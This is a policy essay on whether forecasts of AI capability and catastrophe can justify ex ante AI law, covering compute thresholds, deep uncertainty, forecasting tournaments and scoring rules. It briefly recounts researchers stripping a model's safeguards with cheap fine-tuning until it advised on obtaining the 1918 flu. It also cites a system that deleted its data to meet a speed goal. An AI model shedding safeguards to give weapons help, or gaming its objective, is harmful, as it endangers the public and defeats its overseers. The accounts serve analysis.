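# Objections to regulating AI on the basis of forecasts, and the replies

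## How predictions enter AI law

Anticipatory regulation means adopting legal rules based on a forecast, before the harm they address has occurred. In AI policy, the term covers laws and bills that restrict developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because of what later models might do, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. Critics argue that nobody can predict AI's abilities well enough to justify such rules or to write them well. Defenders reply that a severe enough harm can justify a rule before anyone has measured its probability.

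The dispute over forecasts concerns only AI laws aimed at harms that have yet to happen. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Many such laws address harms already under way, such as deepfakes and biased hiring software.

### Where a law can hold a prediction

A law can rely on predictions in its justification (why act), its scope (which systems it covers) and its duties (what developers must prevent, and how). A hypothetical Advanced Models Act illustrates all three. Its preamble states the legislature's finding that, within a few years, AI models will be able to guide a person without scientific training through making a biological weapon. Its scope clause covers every model whose training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) exceeds 10^26 FLOP.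 Its duty clause requires developers to test these models for weapons knowledge before release and to withhold any that fail.

The finding is an explicit forecast, and the scope clause contains an implicit one. A compute threshold makes sense only while models above it are more likely to be dangerous than models below it. The duty clause depends on two more forecasts, that a test will reveal the danger and that release is the right time to catch it. Any of these forecasts can be wrong even if the others are right. The legislature may be right about biological weapons and still set the threshold in the wrong place, or set the threshold well and require a useless test.

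Real proposals have the same structure. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, justified new rules by the risks of existing models and forecasts of further progress. It proposed to cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, not only those that do, and to identify them initially by very large training compute. The duties included risk assessments before release and, as an option, licences. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use and that the scope should in time reflect data and algorithms as well as compute. They wrote "could" because they thought nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out dangerous, so they were using the weakness of prediction as an argument for the rule.

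### Four things to forecast

People who argue about AI forecasts often have different things in mind. Some forecasts are about inputs, such as training compute. Others are about capabilities, meaning the tasks a system can do when competently used, whether or not anyone has yet had it do them. Forecasts of a system's behaviour, meaning what it does when people run it, are different again, as are forecasts of the harm that society suffers.

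Inputs are the easiest to predict. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, gives about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for its successor, GPT-4. That is a rise of more than sixty-six times, along a trend that had held for over a decade. (The threshold in the Advanced Models Act is almost five times the GPT-4 figure.) Even this trend has limits, because three more generations at the same pace would, by Macgillivray's estimate, take a large share of all the computing power on Earth. The trend also doesn't establish how much a good model must cost. Vicuna's developers spent $300 adapting a public model with conversations from a leading one, and claimed that the result came close to the best models of the day.

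Capabilities are harder to predict. More compute and data have generally produced better models, but no one can tell from that trend which ability will arrive when. Macgillivray's example is three-digit addition and subtraction. Models did no better than chance at these tasks, then did much better without any warning that anyone knew how to interpret.

A model's behaviour can change while its capabilities stay roughly the same. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes an experiment in which MIT researchers asked a Meta language model how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice, though it had presumably learned little new biology.

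The same experiment shows that a harmful answer is still far from causing a pandemic. Arbel and colleagues themselves note that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. Whether anyone dies also depends on laboratory skill, materials and public health. In some fields, it is not even clear whether AI would raise or lower the risk. Anderljung and colleagues observe that AI that finds software flaws could help defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders patch the flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

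Forecasts therefore become less certain as they move from inputs to harm, because each step adds new unknowns to the earlier ones. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance that the next models will use ten times the compute, 60% that they will then have some weapons-related capability, 50% that safeguards will then fail, and 20% that someone will then cause a disaster. The probability of the whole path is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 5%. In this made-up example, the analyst is nearly sure about compute but quite unsure about disaster. The total risk could be higher, since a disaster might come by another path. Analysts can also forecast compute by extending past figures, but they have no such figures for AI-assisted pandemics.

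An objection to one kind of forecast may therefore not apply to the others. Curl and Rozenshtein think it is increasingly difficult for policymakers to identify which professions AI will automate. They may be right, but that is not an objection to the compute threshold in the Advanced Models Act. Cheap imitations like Vicuna are a problem for the threshold, because they could have strong capabilities while falling below it. They don't refute the preamble's finding, however, and if anything they make it more worrying.

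### Rules before harm and rules after it

The Advanced Models Act is an ex ante law, meaning its duties apply before anyone is hurt, as licences, pre-release tests and safety plans do. Ex post rules apply after harm occurs, through damages or prosecution. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the two overlap, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand. Actual statutes also combine them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in September and December 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks in advance and to report critical safety incidents when they happen.

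The drafters of an ex ante rule must predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, they can easily make the rule too broad. An ex post rule lets courts and legislators learn from real cases, but people are hurt in the meantime. Curl and Rozenshtein see more value in prevention where the harm is irreversible or comes too fast for a remedy to matter, as might happen in an attack on critical infrastructure. They expect an effective regime to need both kinds of rule.

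Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Developers of frontier AI know their models better than an agency does, which favours liability. But no company could pay for a pandemic, and a court might never establish whose model had helped to cause it, which favours regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using both is generally better, since regulators lack knowledge and liability deters less when defendants cannot pay or never face a claim. A legislature that leaves severe harm to the courts is therefore also making a prediction, that there will be a solvent defendant to sue.

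### Deep uncertainty and the Collingridge dilemma

How much weight a forecast deserves depends on the evidence behind it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, generally because the situation is too nearly unique to be grouped with others. A fire insurer with records of thousands of houses faces risk. The legislators who wrote the preamble of the Advanced Models Act faced what writers now often call deep uncertainty, because they could list the outcomes but had no well-grounded probabilities for them.

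Knight did not think the boundary between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty was sharp. Even unmeasurable uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by a common feature, and people turn their opinions into odds anyway. AI forecasters group cases by choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Their estimates then depend heavily on whether they class AI with nuclear reactors or with word processors. Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any single gamble as wholly isolated from the others in a lifetime, but he made an exception that bears on catastrophe, for gambles that put the person's whole fortune or life at stake.

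Waiting for better knowledge can also make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a society can still easily steer a technology, it knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, control "has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, attributes the later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and want it to continue. AI adds a physical difficulty, because no later law can call back every copy of a model once its files have been published. Arbel and colleagues note that Llama 2, whose files Meta published, takes up about 140 gigabytes and downloads in a little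 over an hour on a consumer connection.

History does not support the strongest form of Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts air pollution, civil aviation and nuclear power among the successes of recent decades. Pollution was manageable because the chemistry was familiar even where the engines were new. The risks of aviation and nuclear power were harder to calculate, but competent organisations ran the systems and engineers could build in several layers of safety. Regulators began to control car emissions only after millions of polluting cars were on the road, and they still succeeded. According to the article, this kind of success requires that nature not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. It lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the harder cases, a description that fits general-purpose AI fairly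 well. Critics of early AI rules cite Collingridge's point that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, while defenders cite his point that the technology is hard to control later.

### The objection and the reply in outline

The current dispute took shape after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) describes how an argument on social media over whether to regulate present or future harms spread to scientific journals and the press. The 2023 white paper and President Biden's executive order that October turned official attention to frontier models. In 2024, both camps argued over California's SB 1047, a bill aimed at the developers of the largest models.

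The objection runs as follows.

1. The rule rests on a projection from current AI systems to future ones.
2. Such projections are unreliable.
3. An unreliable projection can neither justify a restriction nor guide its drafting.
4. Mistaken rules are costly, and they persist after the mistake has come to light.
5. So lawmakers should wait.

Premise 3 makes two claims. The first, that a poor forecast cannot *justify* a restriction, challenges the preamble of the Advanced Models Act. The second, that a poor forecast cannot *guide* a restriction, challenges the threshold and the test, and would hold even if everyone agreed that the danger was real. Premise 4 explains why a legislature should not simply try a rule and see what happens. A recent article, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), takes the strongest position the conclusion allows. It argues that law must not chase technology at any speed,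 partly because of the danger of regulatory capture (when rules are bent to suit the firms they govern).

The conclusion goes further than the premises justify, though, because they count only against rules that depend on a particular forecast, and a legislature can pass other kinds. Macgillivray accepts almost all of premise 2 but denies that uncertainty is a reason to postpone policy. His model is the American fuel-economy law of 1975, which Congress passed without knowing whether carmakers could meet its targets. By 2022, real-world fuel economy had almost doubled. The comparison is only partly apt, because Congress was unsure about the remedy but knew that cars burned fuel.

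The main reply, which follows Arbel and colleagues, starts from the same ignorance.

1. Nobody can give well-grounded probabilities for AI's future harms, or for its future benefits.
2. Some of the possible harms are catastrophic and irreversible, and their chance is more than trivial.
3. Where a catastrophe is a real possibility and its probability is unknown, lawmakers may act to prevent it without waiting for the probability.
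4. Rules can stop well short of a ban, and lawmakers can relax them later, but nobody can undo a catastrophe.
5. So lawmakers should adopt some ex ante rules now.

The two sides agree that AI's future is hard to predict but disagree about what lawmakers may do given that uncertainty. Arbel and colleagues support premise 3 with maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They also disagree with the objection about whether legislatures in fact loosen rules that turn out to be mistaken.

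The reply also relies on forecasting. "More than trivial" is a rough judgement of probability, which Arbel and colleagues base largely on the stated opinions of AI experts. A critic who thinks those opinions are worthless can reject premise 2. The argument gives a legislator who accepts all of it a reason to act, but it doesn't establish whether 10^26 is the right threshold or which test a model should have to pass.

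## The objection that forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot justify legal limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that a probability of catastrophe cannot justify restrictions like those in the Advanced Models Act. They made the case in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They mean forecasts of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They accept such forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions, and object only when governments use them to justify policy.

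Researchers do give governments such numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10% chance each of causing catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It concludes that governments should act without further delay, and lists regulation, liability and mandatory insurance among the tools.

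### The duty to explain a restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay starts from the principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A policymaker who acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and that explanation has to come from the forecaster. Nobody needs to justify odds on a horse race, because anyone may ignore them. But a law against publishing model files takes something now from people who would have gained from open models, for the sake of a risk they may not believe in.

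Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that the principle would rule out many existing laws and most new ones. Policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when nobody could do more than estimate the risks. He is right about the principle as worded, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many laws. But his reply does not refute a weaker version, which holds that officials owe the public reasons that people can inspect, and that a probability alone is not a reason. If someone predicted an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask for the evidence before they discussed what to do.

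Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a prediction only with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. They argue that none of these can justify a prediction of extinction by AI.

### Asteroids, terrorists and AI

Car insurers estimate risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. No choice of similar drivers, or reference class, is uniquely correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that switching from one to another might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried as reference classes the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

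A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact that wrecked civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises, and extend the pattern to impacts larger than any on record. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The estimated risk is the frequency of impacts above that energy. AI researchers have nothing comparable. Some have tried to work out how much computation a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is far weaker than any in the asteroid model and has no bearing on loss of control.

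Plentiful data would not be enough without the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the chance of an attack falls steadily as the death toll rises. Extending that line to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. The blogger advises against taking that figure seriously, because the pattern held over a thousandfold increase in deaths and the calculation assumes it will hold over a further ten-millionfold increase. A very slight bend in the line would make the answer a thousand times smaller. Even the asteroid estimate leaves out whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid, for which no data exist. That omission is tolerable because an asteroid's path doesn't otherwise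 depend on what people do, whereas most of the problem in AI is what developers and governments do.

### Splitting the risk into steps

Tokson thinks the estimates have a stronger basis than this. AI would cause human extinction only if someone built a system generally more capable than humans, the system did not share human aims, and it then wiped humans out after displacing them. He finds precedents for every step. Computers already outplay people at chess and Go. One system meant to sort data quickly learned to delete all of it because that was fastest. Since humans came to dominate the planet's ecosystems, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step from cases like these and multiply the results.

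This directly answers the complaint about reference classes, because it supplies examples from AI itself for the two steps where the essay found that past cases offered no evidence. It is less helpful for producing a usable number, because a precedent shows that something can happen but not how often. If the precedents justify only "somewhere between 10% and 90%" for each of three steps, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to about 73%.

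The steps also depend on one another. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on an even chance at each of several stages. Trump won the nomination. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who gets through the early ones is more likely to get through the rest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four component probabilities and reports no known expert estimates of them. Tokson has described how a forecaster might explain an estimate. That fairly answers the charge that no explanation is possible, but most of the figures in circulation weren't produced that way.

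### The tournament of 2022

That leaves personal judgement, for which the main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were experts on particular dangers, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Hadshar and the Institute describe four stages: participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. They could earn money for persuading others. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

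Each group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the question that matters most here.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The upper figure for the AI experts is at least a hundred times the lower figure for the superforecasters, and both groups had spent months on the question. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons, they found speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it. The table is also hard to reconcile with the survey Tokson appeals to. He reports that most AI experts in that survey put the risk at 10% or more, while most AI experts in the tournament put it at 3% or less.

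Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because any embarrassing result would come only in the distant future. Some of the organisers had already warned, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), that tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find.

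The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. titotal describes a related survey of 912 college graduates, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 2% when people answered in percentages. Researchers later gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. At least one of the two answers must be wildly wrong, though experts may be more consistent than these members of the public.

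*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Again, neither group changed its estimate much. The Institute's newest figures, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), come from a standing panel and concern a lesser disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. In 2022, the tournament's medians for AI catastrophe were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. The panel's estimate therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves in the next few years, which can be observed.

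The answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's new panel are hard to reconcile with those of the 272 experts who gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks. The new panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance of *any* such event by 2031, even though the threshold for deaths is far lower than for the 18 risks. Both panels could be right only if the 18 risks nearly always occurred together.

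Agreement among forecasters would not be worth much either if it came from copying. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that later forecasters will start from the published medians and adjust them slightly, so that estimates converge without new evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) may contain an example. It reports how 241 language models answered a survey question that AI researchers had answered with everything from 0% to 100%. The models' median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from overlapping bodies of human writing, in which 10% is a familiar figure, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is correct.

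### Two forecasters and a hundred million questions

People trust a weather service if it rains on about 30% of the days when it forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and they don't ask to see its equations. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no track record could settle whom to believe about rare disasters.

Forecasters F and G each predict a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both know every true probability, which is a generous assumption. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same except that G never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster by construction. The question is how many forecasts each must make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score.

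The number of forecasts needed to tell F from G depends on the score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. G's floor, ε, is 0.01. G goes wrong on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so F's average advantage over all events is only of the order of ε² (one in ten thousand) by the logarithmic score and ε³ (one in a million) by the Brier score. Luck affects the scores far more. The essay puts the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores varies by chance by about √(0.1/N). For this variation to be smaller than F's advantage, N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸ (a hundred million), for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or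 10¹² (a trillion), for the Brier score.

Those figures leave out constant factors. F's advantage is close to ε²/4 by the logarithmic score and ε³/3 by the Brier score, and a full calculation gives about 2 × 10⁹ and 2 × 10¹² forecasts, respectively. So the essay's logarithmic figure is, if anything, too low.

A less obvious assumption matters much more. F and G forecast *different* events, so one of them may simply draw luckier questions, and nearly all of those forecasts go towards averaging out that luck. If they forecast the same events, they get identical scores on 99 questions in every hundred, and the luck on those questions cancels. The number needed is then 1.645² (the factor for 95% confidence) times the variance of the difference between their scores, divided by the square of F's average advantage:

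- By the logarithmic score, the variance of the difference is about ε²/4, the same as the advantage itself, and N comes to about 2.7 ÷ (ε²/4), or 110,000.
- By the Brier score, the variance is about ε⁴/3, and N comes to about 2.7 × 3/ε², or 80,000.

Either way, the answer is roughly 10⁵, a thousandth of the smaller figure in the essay. Only about a thousand of those questions concern events with a true chance below 1%. About five of these events would happen, whereas G's forecasts implied that ten would.

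Tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions, so 10⁵ is the fairer figure. No real record comes near it. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes one of the largest forecasting studies, the Good Judgment Project, which collected over a million forecasts between 2011 and 2015 from thousands of volunteers, or hundreds per person. By September 2025, only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers.

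Still, G is a hard case because G's errors are so small. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million is much easier to catch. If 300 comparable and independent dangers each had a 1% chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if none happened, that would count heavily against the forecaster. The scoring problem is real, but the bigger problem is that nobody has 300 events comparable to extinction by AI, and the one event in question reveals almost nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly distinguish a forecast of 3% from one of 0.4%. Survival is 97% likely on the first forecast and 99.6% likely on the second.

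The tournament's early results support this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, although both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. These results weaken the advice Narayanan and Kapoor gave in the original essay. They wrote that if policymakers had to pick one group's numbers, they should pick the superforecasters' lower ones, because trained forecasters tend to beat specialists.

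### Numbers or words

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends putting numbers on such risks. She helped to analyse the tournament and later worked for the forecasting site Metaculus. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers make them in words that readers understand differently. "Negligible", in the essay she is criticising, is an example. Evidence from geopolitics supports her, though it comes from forecasts that researchers could later mark right or wrong. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes the psychologist Barbara Mellers, whose team found that forecasts lose accuracy when phrases or a few broad categories replace numbers. A co-author added that precision helped most with very rare events.

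Readers can misunderstand numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story to show that politicians reduce numerical estimates to general attitudes such as optimism. They add that her figure is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which puts their own threshold for optimism near 0.015%.

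Numbers also let other people check the reasoning. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's figure. The mistake is Hickman's own, but it helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" and "more worried" instead of giving numbers.

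She thinks the events that would precede a catastrophe matter more for policymakers than the headline probability. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find these events by having experts draw up networks of near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk. The gains have been modest so far. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the best single question found by the worried and sceptical groups would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

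### Unreliable estimates and low risk

None of this shows that the risk is small, though Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to suspect that estimates run high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also encourages high estimates, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who guesses too high loses very little. They mention that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but set those aside because they hold that whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That position is not evidence about AI, and someone who thinks developers should have to justify exposing the public to a risk will put the burden on them instead.

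If the estimates carry no information, they cannot support a probability of 0.01% any better than one of 10%. Yet the essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. That claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so Hickman is right to ask how large the increase would be.

Other writers treat the disagreement as a reason to do more. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that two of the field's leading figures, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, differ so widely that at least one camp of experts must be fundamentally wrong. It suggests that this precarious position may call for more drastic steps. That is a better argument for more research than for any particular restriction, because it doesn't show which camp is wrong. Tokson goes further, arguing that a non-trivial chance of catastrophe can justify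 action, though he accepts that regulation might be unjustified if its harm to innovation probably outweighed the harm it prevented.

The objection is strongest against calculations of expected value, which multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Some people also count all the future generations who would never live, and for them almost any probability justifies almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God rational. A legislature that calculated this way would base its answer on the input it knew least about.

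Narayanan and Kapoor accept some forecasts as a basis for policy. People can predict AI milestones, such as scores on capability tests or effects on the economy, and because these come due within a few years, forecasters can build a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that it is hard to choose meaningful milestones. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number. But the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think are a poor guide to what AI will do in the world. They would rather see forecasts of how people's jobs will change or how much armies will spend on AI.

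They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence and to adopt policies that would be worth having across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk were negligible, such as measures that build resilience. But they reject restricting AI development.

The Advanced Models Act falls on both sides of that line. The forecast about biological weapons in its preamble concerns a milestone that researchers could test for without estimating the chance of extinction. The duty to withhold a model is the kind of restriction Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, but the Act's sponsors could defend it by pointing to what a particular model did in a test. They should then explain to the public what the test involved and how a model's answers could lead to deaths.

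## The objection that early rules fix mistaken assumptions in law

A legislature can be right about a danger and still pass the wrong rule against it. It would do so with the Advanced Models Act if it chose the threshold or the test badly. This objection doesn't depend on the probability of catastrophe, so a better forecast of the danger would not resolve it.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, assumes that AI is risky, as aviation and medicines are, and asks where the risk arises and whether a proposed rule acts at that point. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warned in 2025 comments to the White House science office that early rules for a technology with many uses can be too broad and too narrow at once, stopping useful applications while missing harmful ones. Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, points out that even a rule that cures a specific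 harm may leave society worse off if it slows innovation enough.

The critics disagree about why lawmakers get such rules wrong, and so they recommend different remedies.

### AI as a complex system

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) attributes the problem to the technology itself. He treats AI as a complex adaptive system, which keeps changing and has properties nobody could deduce from its parts. Manufacturers can make waterproof materials because water always behaves the same way, but each generation of AI recombines earlier techniques and gains unexpected abilities, so the categories in a statute stop matching the systems it covers. EU lawmakers, for instance, had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act partway through drafting it.

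Schrepel then checked whether EU law makes up for poor foresight by adapting afterwards. He assessed eight digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria. About three-quarters of them require someone to collect data on their effects, but only one requires real-time monitoring. Six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews optional, and under all eight only the European Commission can start a revision. He wrongly claims that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the AI Act's list but cannot remove them. Article 7 also allows it to remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if removing it would not lower overall protection.

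He wants rules that can change faster rather than fewer rules. He would keep liability and basic rights in statute and put technical thresholds in secondary rules that officials can amend quickly. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society could all trigger a review once AI crossed a preset threshold. This fits badly with his claim that nobody can anticipate new abilities, since it is hard to see how lawmakers could then define in advance a threshold for detecting them.

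Complexity can also be a reason to worry about the technology itself. In a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that social and economic relations are so complex that disrupting them can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. He concludes that people urgently need to pay more attention to how the next wave of innovation could affect their institutions. He and Schrepel could both be right, in which case the rule and the technology may each have effects nobody expected.

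### What lawmakers cannot know

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the Nebraska law professor Gregory Dickinson uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem" to argue that the trouble lies in lawmaking. To regulate driverless cars well, a legislature would need to understand sensors and software, as well as how much risk people in different places accept and what they would give up for convenience. Nobody has written most of this down, and some of it doesn't exist until a person has to choose, so collecting more data would not supply it. Researchers have studied moderate drinking for at least a century without settling whether it is harmful, and Dickinson doubts that legislators can do better with generative AI.

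Dickinson's remedy is general law, meaning the existing law of negligence, fraud, product liability and contract, which courts apply to new facts after hearing evidence from both sides. He also prefers standards to rules when technology is changing quickly. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The standard is easier to write but harder to apply, because someone must work out later what it required. That person will know more by then than the legislature did when it wrote the law.

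He supports the argument with a history of public alarm about new technologies. In the 1950s, for example, a psychiatrist's claim that comic books caused delinquency helped bring about Senate hearings and, in 1954, an industry code that constrained publishers for decades. But comics are a poor guide to biological weapons, because the feared harm was mostly to children's morals, and underestimating it could not have killed thousands of people. The knowledge problem is also smaller for catastrophes. Legislators already know that people don't want a pandemic, though they may still not know which precaution would prevent one.

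The economist John Cochrane made an economic version of the argument in response to a July 2026 statement. In it, hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures called for action now to understand AI's economic effects and build "guardrails". Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the broad agreement to the statement's brevity and vagueness. On a Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane applied the usual economic test for regulation, which is that supporters of a rule should identify a market failure, show that the rule could fix it, and consider how the rule might fail. He thinks the signatories did not even identify the market failure. In an earlier essay, summarised by the Hoover Institution, he asked when regulators or experts had ever correctly predicted a new technology's effects on society.

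Cochrane's test works better against forecasts about jobs, the main worry in the statement, than against forecasts about weapons. He recounts how workers displaced by steam engines and tractors found other things to do, so it is not obvious what market failure a rule to protect jobs would correct. But a pandemic would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the AI developer and had no chance to refuse the risk. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, a standard example of market failure. Supporters of a rule would still have to show that it would work.

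### The lesson of the early internet

Defenders of early regulation also cite history, but Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks they misread it. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, California's governor asked a group of experts for a report on AI policy. Their March 2025 draft supported "anticipatory governance" partly by citing a missed opportunity to secure the internet. One of its examples was the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the internet in 1988.

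In a review for the Internet Governance Project, Mueller replies that there was no such opportunity. He takes the draft to be referring to about 1975, when the internet's basic protocol was still six years away and nobody intended the research network for the public. The draft cited a 1976 article on 339 computer crimes, none of which could have involved the internet. Expecting regulators to have known what to do assumes they had today's knowledge. Mueller adds that controls imposed then would probably have protected the telephone companies from competition.

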